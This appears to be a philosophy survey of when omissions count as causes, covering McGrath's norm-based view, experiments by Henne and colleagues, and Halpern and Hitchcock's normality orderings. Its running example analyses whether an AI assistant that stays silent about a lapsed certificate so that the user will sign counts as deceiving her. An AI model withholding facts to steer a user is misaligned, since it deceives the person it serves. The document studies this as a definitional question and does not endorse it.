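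Lavelle and Botterill, in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, use contrast to select explanations. They adapt Peter Lipton's account, on which explaining why one thing happened rather than another means finding a difference between their causal histories. Suppose Alice asks why her plant died when the one next door lived. The owner of that plant watered it, but Barry did not water Alice's, which is a difference. Carlos watered neither, so his omission does not explain the contrast. This seems to explain why nobody mentions Carlos better than irrelevance alone does, but it depends on which plant Alice chooses for comparison. If she asks why hers died while one on Carlos's windowsill lived, his watering is part of the difference.

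### What speakers take for granted

Kaiserman's own proposal starts from words like "can" and "must". An athlete who says that Eric can't jump eight metres is right, even though he could do it on the moon, because she is ignoring possibilities in which he is there. The linguist Angelika Kratzer explains this by saying that the conversation supplies a set of facts that speakers hold fixed and a standard for ranking the remaining possibilities. Something must happen if it happens in all the best-ranked possibilities. Kaiserman holds that c caused e only if, given c, e had to happen in this restricted sense.

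He works through the collision, but the idea also applies to the plant. Suppose we hold the hot weather fixed, and only Barry and Carlos could have watered the plant. Suppose also that speakers expect people to keep their promises and to leave distant strangers' plants alone.

| Barry waters | Carlos waters | The plant | Who departs from what speakers expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Lives | Neither |
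| No | No | Dies | Barry |
| Yes | Yes | Lives | Carlos |
| No | Yes | Lives | Both |

Given that Barry doesn't water the plant, only the second and fourth rows remain. The second ranks higher, and the plant dies in it, so Barry's omission meets the condition. Given that Carlos doesn't water it, the first and second rows remain. The first ranks higher, and the plant lives in it, so Carlos's omission did not cause the death and Alice's denial is true. The result for Barry depends on the ranking covering Carlos as well. If speakers expected only that people keep promises, the second and fourth rows would tie. Since the plant lives in the fourth, Barry's omission would not have made its death necessary either.

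Kaiserman can also explain what is right in Lewis's view. Without a ranking, neither omission alone makes the death necessary, but the two together do. He compares this to two people lifting a table together that neither lifts alone. In that sense, each man's omission was *a cause* of the death, but neither *caused* it. Lewis can be understood as describing causes in this unranked sense, while Alice means something narrower.

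So the same sentence about Carlos can be true in a philosophy seminar and false in Alice's kitchen. Anyone who uses the word "cause" in a legal rule or a definition of deception still has to say which ranking applies. Kaiserman raises this question for the law of injuries but leaves it largely open.

### What could easily have happened

Bernstein, in *Omissions as Possibilities*, looks for a difference between the two men that doesn't depend on promises. A technician eats a snack when he should be checking a plane, and the plane crashes. Barack Obama didn't check the plane either. For Bernstein, an omission connects something that actually happened, such as the snack, to something that could have happened in its place. It must meet two conditions:

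- The omission passes the but-for test.
- The omitted act occurs in a possible world close to the actual one.

Closeness depends on how much would have to be different. The technician only had to put down his snack, but Obama would have had to learn that the plane needed checking, know how to do it and get to the airport. Barry and Carlos differ in much the same way. Bernstein sets no sharp limit, and she leaves unclear the case of an aviation enthusiast standing near the plane who could have done the check.

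She calls the nearby omissions "causally salient" rather than causes, because the omitted act happens only in another possible world and she denies that anything there can cause an event here. A definition that requires a cause would therefore exclude Barry, unless it were widened to include salient omissions.

Bernstein's account distinguishes Barry from Carlos, but it has trouble distinguishing one neighbour from another. Suppose a nosy neighbour passes Alice's visibly wilting plant every day. She could have watered it as easily as Barry, yet many people would hold only Barry responsible, because he promised. Beebee's objection that norms alone determine which omissions we count as causes seems strongest here. Bernstein replies that the two omissions are equally close, and that the promise affects responsibility separately. She adds that the promise can matter less in an emergency. If two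 surgeons stand idle in an operating room while a patient dies, both are responsible, even if only one is on duty.

Bernstein also responds to Beebee's example of a dog owner whose neglect is so habitual that a visit to the vet was never a close possibility. She says that in such cases the owner may be responsible for failing to correct the habit earlier. This explains why we blame him, but the visit to the vet was still not a close possibility.

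A close omission is not always blameworthy either. In another of her examples, Billy considers pouring salt into Suzy's drink as a mean joke but decides against it. He doesn't know that she urgently needs the electrolytes, and she dies. He came very close to saving her, but his ignorance excuses him.

### The right level of detail

Another way to reduce the number of causes is to choose the one most proportional to the effect, meaning the one with the right amount of detail. If a bird has learned to peck at blue things and pecks at a turquoise tile, the tile's being blue is a better candidate than its being turquoise, since the bird would have pecked at any other shade of blue. Dowe proposed in 2010 that people who count absences as causes could use this idea. If a plant dies for lack of water, "not watered by Barry while humming" is too specific, because Barry could have saved the plant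 without humming. "Not watered by Barry" is also too specific, because someone else could have watered it. "Not receiving any substance" is too general, because apple juice would not have helped. That leaves the plant's not receiving water as the cause.

Bernstein argues that this ranking by detail does not work for negative properties. Turquoise is a way of being blue, and two turquoise things resemble each other more closely than two blue things need to. But "not turquoise" and "not blue" aren't related in that way. The number 17 is not blue, but being the number 17 is hardly a way of being not-blue in the same sense that turquoise is a way of being blue.

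Her other objection would apply even if the ranking worked. The puzzle about omissions is how to choose between Barry and Carlos, but "not watered by Barry" and "not watered by Carlos" are equally detailed, so proportionality cannot favour either one. It counts a property of the plant as the cause instead, so on this view Barry's omission did not cause the plant's death. Dowe admits that this is counterintuitive. Bernstein thinks it defeats the purpose, since someone who wanted to hold Barry responsible could not cite any cause outside the plant.

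### Everyone who kept quiet

If Lewis is right, everyone who would have corrected the user's belief about the certificate by speaking up, from the assistant to the stranger on another continent, was a cause of her continuing to believe it. If deception is defined as intentionally causing a false belief, then only knowledge and intention can distinguish those who deceived her from those who didn't. The stranger has never heard of the lapse, so he can't have meant to conceal it. The clerk knew, but if he recorded the lapse and thought no more about it, he had no intention regarding the user. The supplier's sales staff deceived her if they kept quiet so that she would sign, and so did the assistant if it had the same aim.

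The advantage of this view is that the causal part of the definition no longer depends on anyone's duties. Two auditors who disagree about what the assistant should have said can still agree that a correction would have changed the user's mind. The assistant also can't avoid meeting the definition by staying silent instead of deleting a colleague's email.

But the definition now covers people whom few would call deceivers. Suppose the director of a rival firm knows about the lapse and says nothing, hoping that the user will sign and regret it. He has the knowledge and the intention, and her belief depends on his silence, so by this definition he deceived her. Bernstein's condition would not exclude him, because he could easily have telephoned her. An inspector who is bound by confidentiality and means to keep the secret would also count as a deceiver. To exclude these people, the definition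 would have to require that the deceiver owed the user the truth, which brings back the question about duties that the causal part avoided.

The view also makes it much harder to excuse someone on the ground that they did not cause a harm. Baltimore notes that Lewis seems to make moral responsibility for a result depend on causal responsibility for it. That requirement usually clears people who had nothing to do with a harm, but on this view it clears only those who could not have prevented the harm by speaking. Everything else depends on intention, and an assistant that keeps quiet so that the user will sign may behave exactly like one that never connected the lapse with her contract.

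## Third view: only absences that depart from a norm are causes

Bernstein counts Barry's promise as a reason to hold him responsible but keeps it out of her account of causation. McGrath thinks the promise is part of what makes his omission a cause.

She reaches this view after rejecting several other conditions. One is that an omission is a cause only if the missing act is what would have saved the plant, had anything saved it. Suppose Larry, who likes to see plants die, promises to water one and never does. If anything had saved it, it would have been Andrew, a neighbour who nearly walked past, and who would have noticed the plant drooping and broken in to water it. Larry's omission still seems to be a cause. Another condition is that someone morally ought to have performed the missing act. This fits Larry's case, but an alarm clock has no moral duties and can still make its owner late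 by not ringing. A third condition is that it was reasonable to expect the missing act, but what is reasonable to expect depends on the evidence. If Larry leaves false evidence that innocent Iris will do the watering, it becomes reasonable to expect her to save the plant, and this condition would wrongly count her staying away as a cause.

McGrath concludes that the condition must be normative but wider than morality, and she settles on what is normal, meaning what is supposed to happen. On her account, an omission causes an event if and only if both occur and one of these is true:

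- The missing event would have been a normal preventer of the outcome. That is, if something had prevented the outcome, it would have been normal, by some standard that the actual situation sets, for an event of the missing type to have done so.
- The missing event would have been a normal preventer of something else, which in turn caused the outcome.

If something had saved Alice's plant, it would have been normal for Barry's watering to do so, because he had promised to water it, but not for Carlos's. The other condition covers effects further down the causal chain. Suppose a bug that feeds on the plant dies too. Barry promised nothing about the bug, but his omission still counts as a cause of its death, because it caused the plant's death, which caused the bug's.

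### What counts as normal

The standards can be of almost any kind. Some are prescriptive, such as the rule that people keep their promises. Local customs count too, so a man's failure to wear a yarmulke in a synagogue can cause shock. Others are functional, such as the standard that alarm clocks ring at the set time or that hearts pump blood. Still others are statistical, as in McGrath's example of Alan, who hikes into a forest every week to water a plant. One dry week he forgets, and the plant dies. He doesn't own any of the forest and hasn't promised anyone anything, but his habit sets a standard, so his omission was a cause of the plant's death.

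Being normal isn't the same as being usual. It is normal for tadpoles to become frogs, although most of them get eaten first.

Standards can also conflict. Larry lies so regularly that breaking his promise is normal for him, but it is abnormal by the standard of promising. McGrath holds that an omission needs to be abnormal by only one standard, so Larry's failure to keep his promise is a cause. Likewise, if Larry always lies about his age and for once doesn't, his not lying can cause a friend to put a forty-first candle on his cake, even though people normally answer questions honestly.

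Letting customs count as norms creates a problem, which Fearnley (2023) illustrates in *What Would Have Been and What Should Have Been* with a dinner party. Tamsin and Bill live together in a place where custom expects women to do the housework. A guest remarks on the dust, and both hosts feel ashamed. By the local standard, Tamsin's dusting would have been a normal preventer of their shame and Bill's would not. The view therefore implies that her failure to dust caused the shame and his didn't, though he could have dusted just as easily. A defender could exclude unjust customs, but would then need to know which customs are unjust before knowing what caused what.

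Fearnley also argues that McGrath's account leaves out some omissions that it should count as causes. In one example, a president rejects her advisers' urging to launch a nuclear attack, and the 50 million residents of the target country remain unharmed. We could appropriately ask the president why she held back, as we ask people about things they are responsible for. But on McGrath's account the president's restraint was not a cause, because a nuclear attack is not a normal way to prevent people from remaining unharmed. McGrath might reply that presidents are supposed to follow their advisers, which would supply a standard. Her account allows so many kinds of standard that she can probably find one for most awkward cases, but this also makes it hard to tell in advance which omissions the account excludes.

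Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, places the view in Thomson's *Causation* (2003) in the same family, because she too lets norms affect which absences are causes. Thomson takes omissions to be states of affairs, which, unlike events, need not happen anywhere in particular. But Carlos's not watering the plant is as much a state of affairs as Barry's, so we still need the norm to distinguish the two men.

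The obvious objection to all such views is that causation is a natural relation, with nothing normative about it. McGrath replies that causation by absence does not require people, since a lack of rain could kill plants in a world where no one existed. She also doubts that the natural and the normative are sharply opposed, because biologists say, for instance, that it is normal for a peacock's tail to attract a mate. Whether norms make causation subjective is a further question, and the answer may differ for biological norms and social norms, such as the norm of keeping promises.

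### Abnormal absences and normal preventers

Many writers summarise McGrath's view as the claim that absences are causes only if they are abnormal. Vaassen calls this the categorical claim and cites Halpern and Hitchcock among those who attribute it to McGrath. McGrath's actual view agrees with the categorical claim about Barry and Carlos, but it depends on whether the missing event would have been a normal way for the outcome to be prevented, supposing something had prevented it, rather than on whether the absence itself was abnormal.

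McGrath doesn't accept the categorical claim, as one of her examples shows. Little Theodora believes that Big Bird has not wandered into her yard, and McGrath says that his absence caused this belief. His absence isn't abnormal. But beliefs are supposed to be true, so if Theodora had not formed this belief, it would have been normal for Big Bird's arrival to be the reason.

### What people say about omissions

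In a paper subtitled *Not Watering Plants*, Henne and colleagues tested the categorical claim on ordinary speakers. None of their six experiments involves a plant.

In one experiment, about withheld information, participants read about an invented game in which players called Bashers throw balls at the other team's Runners. Zach, a Basher, doesn't tell Harmon, a Runner on his team, where the opposing Basher is, and that Basher knocks Harmon out of the game. The rules let Bashers talk to their Runners in one version and forbid it in the other. In another experiment, Janet is supposed to oil a machine, neither she nor Kate does so, and it breaks down. Kate is Janet's backup in one version but has no such job in the other. Participants said whether the omission caused the outcome and how confident they were. Henne and colleagues combined these answers into a score from 1 (a very confident no)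 to 14 (a very confident yes).

| Omission | Participants analysed | Abnormal: said it was a cause | Normal: said it was a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zach doesn't tell Harmon | 58 | 72% (mean score 9.79) | 24% (mean score 4.55) |
| Kate doesn't oil the machine | 65 | 92% (mean score 12.14) | 21% (mean score 4.07) |

Most participants therefore denied that the normal omissions were causes at all, as Alice does about Carlos, rather than just calling them weaker causes. Participants also accepted more than one cause. When Kate was the backup, 95% also said that Janet's omission caused the breakdown.

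People might answer such questions by guessing what the experimenter wants to hear, so another experiment tested their memory instead. Participants read that Kate's not oiling the machine "allowed" it to break down, and later had to fill in the missing verb. Of the 136 people analysed, 71% wrongly remembered a form of "cause" when she was the backup, against 48% when she wasn't. The difference supports the view that norms influence causal judgments. But 48% is a high rate for a normal omission if people don't regard such omissions as causes at all.

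In the last experiment, Henne and colleagues tested Beebee's claim that people call omissions causes because they confuse causing with explaining. They asked 148 economics students either whether Kate's omission caused the breakdown or whether the machine broke down because of it. The students also took a short test of how well they resist tempting wrong answers. Henne and colleagues expected that, if Beebee was right, high scorers would be less willing to call the omission a cause, but they found no such effect. They admit that a negative result proves little. The average answers to the two questions were almost identical, at 10.73 and 10.63, as one would expect if people don't distinguish causing from explaining. The experiment therefore seems to me to leave Beebee's claim about as plausible as it was before.

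These results are about what people say. To draw a conclusion about causation itself, Henne and colleagues argue that ordinary use partly determines what the word "causation" applies to, and that this use depends heavily on norms. Someone who thinks ordinary speakers are mistaken can accept every result and reject that argument. McGrath also allows that ordinary speakers may be mistaken. If her account fails as a theory of causation, it may still describe when people are willing to assert that an omission caused something. Those who think people are wrong would then know more exactly what mistake they have to explain.

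Henne himself later had doubts. In an experiment in *Omissions, Causation, and Modality* (Henne, 2019), participants saw a machine with a loose wire, a battery and a speaker, and chose whether the wire's not touching the battery "causes" or "allows" the speaker to play music. A safety switch determined whether the wire was supposed to touch the battery. People who saw only the actual situation chose "causes" slightly more often when the lack of contact was abnormal. In a follow-up with 557 participants, Henne also showed them other possible states of the machine and told them which combination was physically impossible. He found no significant effect of the norm, and a version with a football video game gave similar results.

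Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding a reversed one. But norms may matter mainly because they make people think of an alternative they would otherwise overlook, and they may matter less once someone has set out all the alternatives. That would be awkward for McGrath's view, which requires the norm to make a difference however carefully people think. It would not show that dependence is enough for causation, either. Setting out all the alternatives shows only that the plant depended on Carlos as much as on Barry, and careful speakers still deny that Carlos killed it.

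### Two revolvers

Vaassen argues against both norm-based views with two versions of Schaffer's gun.

In a single-action revolver, the shooter cocks the hammer by hand, and the sear holds it back until someone pulls the trigger. After that, the sear no longer blocks the hammer, and this absence of blocking seems to be a cause of the shot, since leaving it out puts a gap in the chain from trigger to bullet. But the absence is statistically normal, because guns are uncocked most of the time and the sear then blocks nothing. It is also functionally normal, because the sear is supposed to release the hammer when someone pulls the trigger. The categorical claim that only abnormal absences are causes implies that this one is not a cause, so the claim seems to be false.

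One might object that we shouldn't take the trigger pull into account, since almost any effect looks normal given its cause. Vaassen accepts this objection for statistical norms but not for functional ones. To judge whether a barometer is working properly, we have to know what caused its reading. A high reading indicates that it is working if high pressure caused the reading, but indicates a fault if the needle is stuck.

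McGrath's own account works well for this revolver. If something had prevented the shot in a normal way, the shooter would most likely have cocked the gun and never pulled the trigger, and the sear would have held the hammer back. The sear's blocking of the hammer is therefore a normal preventer of the shot, and the absence of that blocking is a cause.

In a double-action revolver, one pull of the trigger cocks the hammer and then releases it. The sear could prevent the shot only if the pull cocked the hammer and then failed to release it, which would be a malfunction. So the sear's blocking the hammer is not a normal preventer of the shot, and by McGrath's definition, the sear's not blocking it is not a cause. Vaassen finds this as hard to believe as the same verdict about the single-action gun.

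Her defenders have several possible replies:

- **The sear is the most normal preventer available.** If every way of stopping the shot is abnormal, perhaps the least abnormal one will do. Vaassen asks us to imagine that the sear is the most reliable part of the gun and that every other part fails half the time. A failure of the sear would then be the least normal way to prevent the shot, yet the release of the hammer still seems to cause it.
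- **Some other standard applies.** Holding hammers back is what sears are for, whatever happens in this design. One standard is enough for McGrath, so she could use this one. The difficulty is to say why the purpose of sears in general should count when the purpose of this one doesn't.
- **There is no absence.** If Skow is right that the sear's ceasing to push is an event and not an omission, the single-action revolver is no counterexample to a claim about absences. The reply is less secure for the double-action one, where the sear may never hold the hammer at all and so has nothing to stop doing.
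- **The absence is not a cause.** Vaassen concedes that surveys might show that people don't regard such absences as causes, which would leave only the worry about gaps.

I think the last reply is stronger for the double-action revolver than he allows. In that gun, the shooter's finger compresses the spring and the spring drives the hammer, so a connected process runs from the finger to the bullet whether or not the sear's absence counts as part of it. Denying that the absence is a cause therefore doesn't leave the gap that made the same denial so unattractive for the single-action gun. But a defender who gives this reply has to say that the sear's absence is a cause in one gun and not in the other, although the hammer falls in the same way in both.

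### A system that withholds by design

The two revolvers have close counterparts in systems that handle messages. Suppose the user's supplier runs the system that delivers safety notices to customers, and has designed it to hold back any notice that a certificate has lapsed. An inspector sends such a notice. The system holds it back, as intended, and the user signs the contract still believing that the certificate is valid. She would have given up that belief if the notice had arrived.

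The non-delivery was normal by the standard of how the system was meant to work. If only abnormal absences are causes and this is the right standard, the non-delivery did not cause her to keep the false belief. A system that lost the notice through a fault would have caused her to keep it, whereas one that suppressed every such notice on purpose would not. The supplier could then ensure that the system's silence never counted as deception, on the causal definition, just by specifying that the system stay silent.

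On McGrath's account, whether the missing notice caused the user's ignorance depends on the system's design. The system might deliver notices unless someone switches on a hold. In that case, if the user had learned of the lapse in a normal way, the hold would have been off and the notice would have reached her, so its absence was a cause. Alternatively, the system might have no such switch, and the arrival of a notice might trigger its suppression. A notice could then get through only if something broke, just as the sear can stop the double-action revolver only by jamming. Judged by how this system itself works, the non-delivery was not a cause, although the user is equally uninformed in both cases.

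McGrath can avoid this result by choosing another standard. In one of her examples, a customer asks a bank teller for the combination of the safe, and he answers truthfully. His answer is correct by the standards of conversation but incorrect by those of the bank, and both standards apply. Similarly, whatever this supplier has specified, messaging systems in general are supposed to deliver messages, and suppliers are supposed to disclose a lapsed certificate. She should probably not rely on the standard she used for Theodora, that beliefs are supposed to be true. That standard leaves open who is supposed to correct a false belief, so the stranger on another continent might count as a cause too.

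The closest experimental evidence, the case of Zach's silence, gives this reply little support. Teammates are supposed to help each other win, and a ban on talking doesn't obviously remove that standard. Yet only 7 of the 29 people who read about the ban said that his silence was a cause. Most participants seem to have let the rule of the game override the standard. But Harmon presumably knew the rule and could look out for himself, whereas the user doesn't know that the system is keeping anything from her.

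## How defaults and normality orderings work in causal models

McGrath explains "normal" mostly through examples, so readers have to judge each new case for themselves. Other writers have tried to make the idea precise by building it into structural equation models. They had a reason besides omissions to do this, because the problem of isomorphism also arises between stories in which people act.

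In one story, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a lit match in it. Either would have been enough to burn the forest down. In the other, which Hitchcock based on an example by the philosopher Eric Hiddleston, an assassin carrying a lethal poison has a change of heart and leaves it out of his victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralised the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives.

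| | The fire | The antidote |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | L = 1: lightning strikes | N = 1: the assassin adds no poison |
| Another condition | M = 1: the arsonist drops a match | B = 1: the bodyguard adds the antidote |
| Outcome | F = 1: the forest burns | V = 1: the victim survives |
| Equation | F = max(L, M) | V = max(N, B) |
| Actual values | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The expression max(L, M) is the larger of the two values, so the forest burns if either L or M is 1. The equation for the victim's survival has the same form, since the victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote. Yet Halpern and Hitchcock think it reasonable to call the match a cause of the fire, while they expect most people to deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival.

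The Halpern-Pearl definition cannot capture this difference. As with the two rock-throwers, it tests whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause while holding fixed some variables that lie off the path between them.

We can show that the match was a cause by setting L to 0, which removes the lightning. The forest then burns if M is 1 and doesn't burn if M is 0. We can show that the antidote was a cause in the same way, by setting N to 0, so that the assassin does poison the coffee. The victim then lives if B is 1 and dies if B is 0. Every step in one argument has a counterpart in the other, so a definition that uses only the equations and the actual values implies either that both the match and the antidote were causes or that neither was.

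### Default and deviant values

In separate 2007 papers, Hitchcock and Hall proposed distinguishing each variable's default value from its deviant ones, as Gallow later did with his neurons. Hall counts something as a cause if the outcome depends on it in a reduction, his term for a simpler version of the situation. Roughly, a reduction may return deviant variables to their defaults but may not make default ones deviant. Lightning is deviant, so removing it gives a reduction in which the fire depends on the match. The victim's survival depends on the antidote only if the assassin adds poison. Adding none is the default, so no reduction includes the poison, and the antidote is not a cause.

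Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, interprets Hitchcock's proposal as a set of constraints on models. If a model meets them, the Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same answers as it would with normality added explicitly. He points out that both proposals rely on an understood notion of what is normal. A modeller might, for example, take a system's default to be its state at some starting time, or the course it would follow if nothing disturbed it. These can differ, since a moving object in space keeps moving if undisturbed.

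Halpern objects that what is normal for a variable can depend on the context. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors and assigns one to Billy, who is mildly ill. That doctor forgets to give Billy his medicine, no other doctor gives it to him, and he is still ill the next day. It would have been normal for the assigned doctor to treat him, but not for any of the other 99. Because the hospital could have assigned any of the 100, no doctor has a fixed default of treating Billy or of not treating him.

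### Ranking whole worlds

To allow for this, Halpern ranks worlds instead of single values. A world here is a complete list of the variables' values. Each world has a rank, usually a whole number, and a higher number means that the world is less normal. He ranks the hospital's worlds as follows:

| Rank | Who treats Billy | Number of worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody, and he has no assigned doctor | 1 |
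| 1 | His assigned doctor | 100 |
| 2 | Nobody, although he has an assigned doctor | 100 |
| 3 | A doctor other than his assigned one | 9,900 |

He then adds a requirement to the Halpern-Pearl definition. The changes that reveal a cause must hold in a world ranked no higher than the actual world, which has rank 2. The world in which the assigned doctor treats Billy has rank 1, so this doctor's omission was a cause of Billy still being ill. Any world in which another doctor treats him has rank 3, so the other 99 omissions were not causes.

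The requirement comes from an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. When people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to change what was exceptional and keep what was routine. If someone who always leaves work at 5:30 gets home late because of unusually bad traffic, people blame the traffic, even though leaving earlier would also have got him home on time.

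Halpern considered requiring a strictly more normal world but decided this was too strong. If a candidate wins by six votes to five and every pattern of votes is equally normal, no world is more normal than the actual one, so the stricter requirement would imply that none of the six voters was a cause of the victory.

He also claims to have solved the antidote case, but his ranks don't support this. In his ranking, worlds with neither poison nor antidote have rank 0, those with just one of them have rank 1, and those with both have rank 2. The actual world has only the antidote, and the world that would show the antidote to be a cause has only the poison, so both have rank 1. The poison-only world therefore meets the requirement, and the antidote still counts as a cause. Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, found the same tie in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*.

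Huber repairs the definition by changing the comparison, so that the altered world must be at least as normal as the most normal world in which the side variables have their actual values. In the antidote story, the side variable is the poison, and the most normal world without poison has no antidote either. That world has rank 0, so the world with only the poison, at rank 1, is less normal and fails the test. The match still counts as a cause of the fire, because a world with neither lightning nor match is more normal than any world with lightning.

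### Extended causal models

Halpern and Hitchcock avoid the tie by dropping the assumption that any two worlds can be compared for normality. Their "extended causal model" consists of variables, their equations, and a normality ordering on worlds. They write s ⪰ t when world s is at least as normal as world t. If s ⪰ t but not t ⪰ s, then s is strictly more normal, written s ≻ t. If s ⪰ t and t ⪰ s, the two are equally normal, written s ≡ t.

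The ordering is a partial preorder. "Preorder" means that every world is at least as normal as itself, and that if s ⪰ t and t ⪰ u, then s ⪰ u. "Partial" means that some worlds may be incomparable, meaning neither is at least as normal as the other. This is different from being equally normal, which requires each to be at least as normal as the other.

The Halpern-Pearl definition then needs only one more condition, that the witness must be at least as normal as the actual world. This excludes witnesses that are less normal than the actual world or incomparable with it.

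The ordering also makes causation a matter of degree. A candidate cause may have several witnesses, and a witness is best if none of the others is more normal. Halpern and Hitchcock grade causes by their best witnesses. They expect people to be more willing to call something a cause the more normal its best witness is compared with those of rival candidates. On this account, people call a candidate "the" cause when its best witness is the most normal.

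None of this changes what would have happened, which the equations settle by themselves.

To rank worlds, a modeller can start from what is typical for each variable. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that variables typically follow their equations, unless there is some reason to think otherwise, so the effects of typical events are typical too. They then use two rough guidelines:

- One world is more normal than another if at least one variable is more typical in it and none is less typical.
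- Two worlds are incomparable if each is more typical than the other in some variable, unless there is a special reason to give one variable more weight.

For example, a fire needs both a lit match and oxygen. A world without oxygen is too abnormal to serve as a witness that oxygen caused the fire, so only the match counts as a cause. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen counts as a cause too.

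### Four orderings for the plant

The equation for Alice's plant was D = H × (1 − W). If we write each world as (H, W, D), three worlds matter:

- (1, 0, 1) is the actual world, in which it is hot, the neighbour doesn't water the plant, and it dies.
- (0, 0, 0) is the witness for the heat. It is cool, and the plant lives without water from the neighbour.
- (1, 1, 0) is the witness for the omission. It is hot, but the neighbour waters the plant and it lives.

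Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the main views about omissions correspond to different ways of ordering these worlds.

| View | Ordering | The neighbour's omission |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes (Beebee, Moore) | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 1, 0) | Not a cause |
| Omissions are always causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | (0, 0, 0) ≡ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | As good a cause as the heat |
| Omissions are secondary causes (Dowe, Hall) | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | A cause, but not as good as the heat |
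| Omissions that break a norm are causes (McGrath) | (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) only if the neighbour was supposed to water | A cause only if she was supposed to water |

Treating absences as always typical makes 0 the typical value of both H and W, and gives the ordering on which omissions are never causes. Both variables take their typical values in (0, 0, 0), only W does in (1, 0, 1), and neither does in (1, 1, 0). The heat is a cause on all four views.

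The views of Lewis and Dowe are harder to tell apart. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that someone who thinks omissions are always causes could use almost the same ordering as someone who thinks them secondary, but with a much smaller gap in normality between the two witnesses. But a preorder only ranks worlds by normality and doesn't measure the gaps between them, so the two views have the same ordering unless the two witnesses are equally normal.

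The first ordering also captures only part of the view it represents. Beebee argues that omissions are not causes because they are not events, a reason unrelated to normality. Moore also denies that Billy caused the bombing by shooting down the enemy fighter. But if absences are typical, the world in which Billy doesn't shoot is more normal than the actual one, so his shot counts as a cause. To reach Moore's verdict on both cases, a modeller would need a separate reason to rank that world lower.

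The ordering based on norms distinguishes Barry from Carlos. With S for Carlos's watering, the equation was D = H × (1 − W) × (1 − S). Barry promised to water the plant, so 1 is typical for W, while 0 is typical for S. Writing the worlds as (H, W, S, D), we get:

(1, 1, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 0, 1, 0)

In the actual world, shown in the middle, neither Barry nor Carlos waters the plant. Barry's omission was a cause because the world where he waters it, on the left, is more normal than the actual one. The world where Carlos waters it, on the right, is less normal, so his omission was not a cause.

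Halpern and Hitchcock's definition can count a normal absence as a cause, as Vaassen's single-action revolver shows. Once someone has pulled the trigger, the sear typically doesn't block the hammer. But the definition also lets us change whether the trigger is pulled. If nobody pulls it and the sear blocks the hammer, there is no shot, and that world is more normal than the actual one. If the sear did not block the hammer, the cocked gun would fire whether or not anyone pulled the trigger. So the definition counts the absence of blocking as a cause, although it was normal.

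The same argument fails for the double-action revolver, because if nobody pulls the trigger, the gun doesn't fire, whatever the sear does. The only witness is a world in which someone pulls the trigger and the sear jams, which is less normal than what happened. The ordering therefore gives the same result as McGrath's account for both guns, and Vaassen's objection about the double-action revolver also applies to the ordering.

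### The needless antidote

In the antidote story, the assassin typically adds no poison (N = 1) and the bodyguard typically adds no antidote (B = 0). Written as (N, B, V), the actual world is (1, 1, 1) and the antidote's only witness is (0, 0, 0). N is more typical in the actual world and B is more typical in the witness, so the two worlds are incomparable in normality and the antidote is not a cause. The worlds in the fire example have the same values, but 0 is typical for both the lightning and the match. The witness is therefore more normal than the actual world, and the match is a cause.

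The assassin's restraint has the same witness as the antidote, so it isn't a cause of the victim's survival either. Halpern and Hitchcock don't find this especially counterintuitive. They add that a variable for whether any poison is neutralised would rule out the antidote as a cause without using normality.

Some readers objected that poisoning drinks is typical of assassins. If it were typical in this story, the witness would be more normal than the actual world, and the antidote would be a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that poisoning is morally wrong and is unusual from the victim's point of view.

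Incomparability also matters for omissions. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock about a neighbour who agrees to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. Watering is typical given her agreement but atypical given her past behaviour. If this makes the worlds where she does and doesn't water incomparable, her omission was not a cause. McGrath would disagree, because she thinks an omission need only be abnormal by one standard. Halpern and Hitchcock leave the choice of ordering to further experiments and argument. They suspect that people might blame this neighbour just as much but would be less inclined to call her a cause, because they would assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing her.

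### When what is typical depends on something else

In another of Hitchcock's examples, two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled an assassination. One puts an antidote in the drink (A = 1), and the other adds poison (P = 1) only after that. The victim survives (V = 1). The equations are P = A and V = max(A, 1 − P). Many people deny that the antidote caused the survival, because adding it brought about the only threat.

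If 0 is typical for both A and P, the ordering gives the opposite answer. With worlds written as (A, P, V), the actual world is (1, 1, 1) and the antidote's witness is (0, 1, 0). A takes its typical value only in the witness, and P is the same in both worlds, so the witness is more normal and the antidote counts as a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock call this a subtle mistake. They say we should rank the second bodyguard's possible responses to the first by how typical they are. The most typical is never to add poison, the next is to add it only when the antidote is already there, which is deceitful but harmless, and the least typical is to add it whatever the first bodyguard does, which is murderous. In the witness world, the second bodyguard adds poison without any antidote, so he behaves less typically than he actually did, while the first bodyguard behaves more typically. The witness world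 and the actual world are therefore incomparable, and the antidote is not a cause.

This treatment makes an exception to the assumption that variables typically follow their equations. A modeller can avoid the exception by adding a variable for the second bodyguard's intentions. Halpern and Hitchcock conjecture that a modeller can always construct a suitable variable, but they can't guarantee that it will represent anything real.

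A referee raised another difficulty. A dam holds in abnormally heavy rain, and a town escapes a flood. Dams typically hold, so the dam's holding doesn't seem to count as a cause of the town's escape. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that it would not be atypical for the dam to break in such rain, even though its actual behaviour doesn't depend on the weather.

These replies are reasonable, but in each one the ordering was chosen to fit the desired verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock intend their framework to represent many kinds of causal judgement, not to settle which ordering is correct. They add that people can still give reasons for or against an ordering, as a lawyer would have to in court.

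### Does the grading match what people say?

One test is an experiment that Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published in 2008. In its scenario, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the claim that the assistant did. This fits the grading, because a world in which only the assistant takes a pen is more normal than one in which only the professor does.

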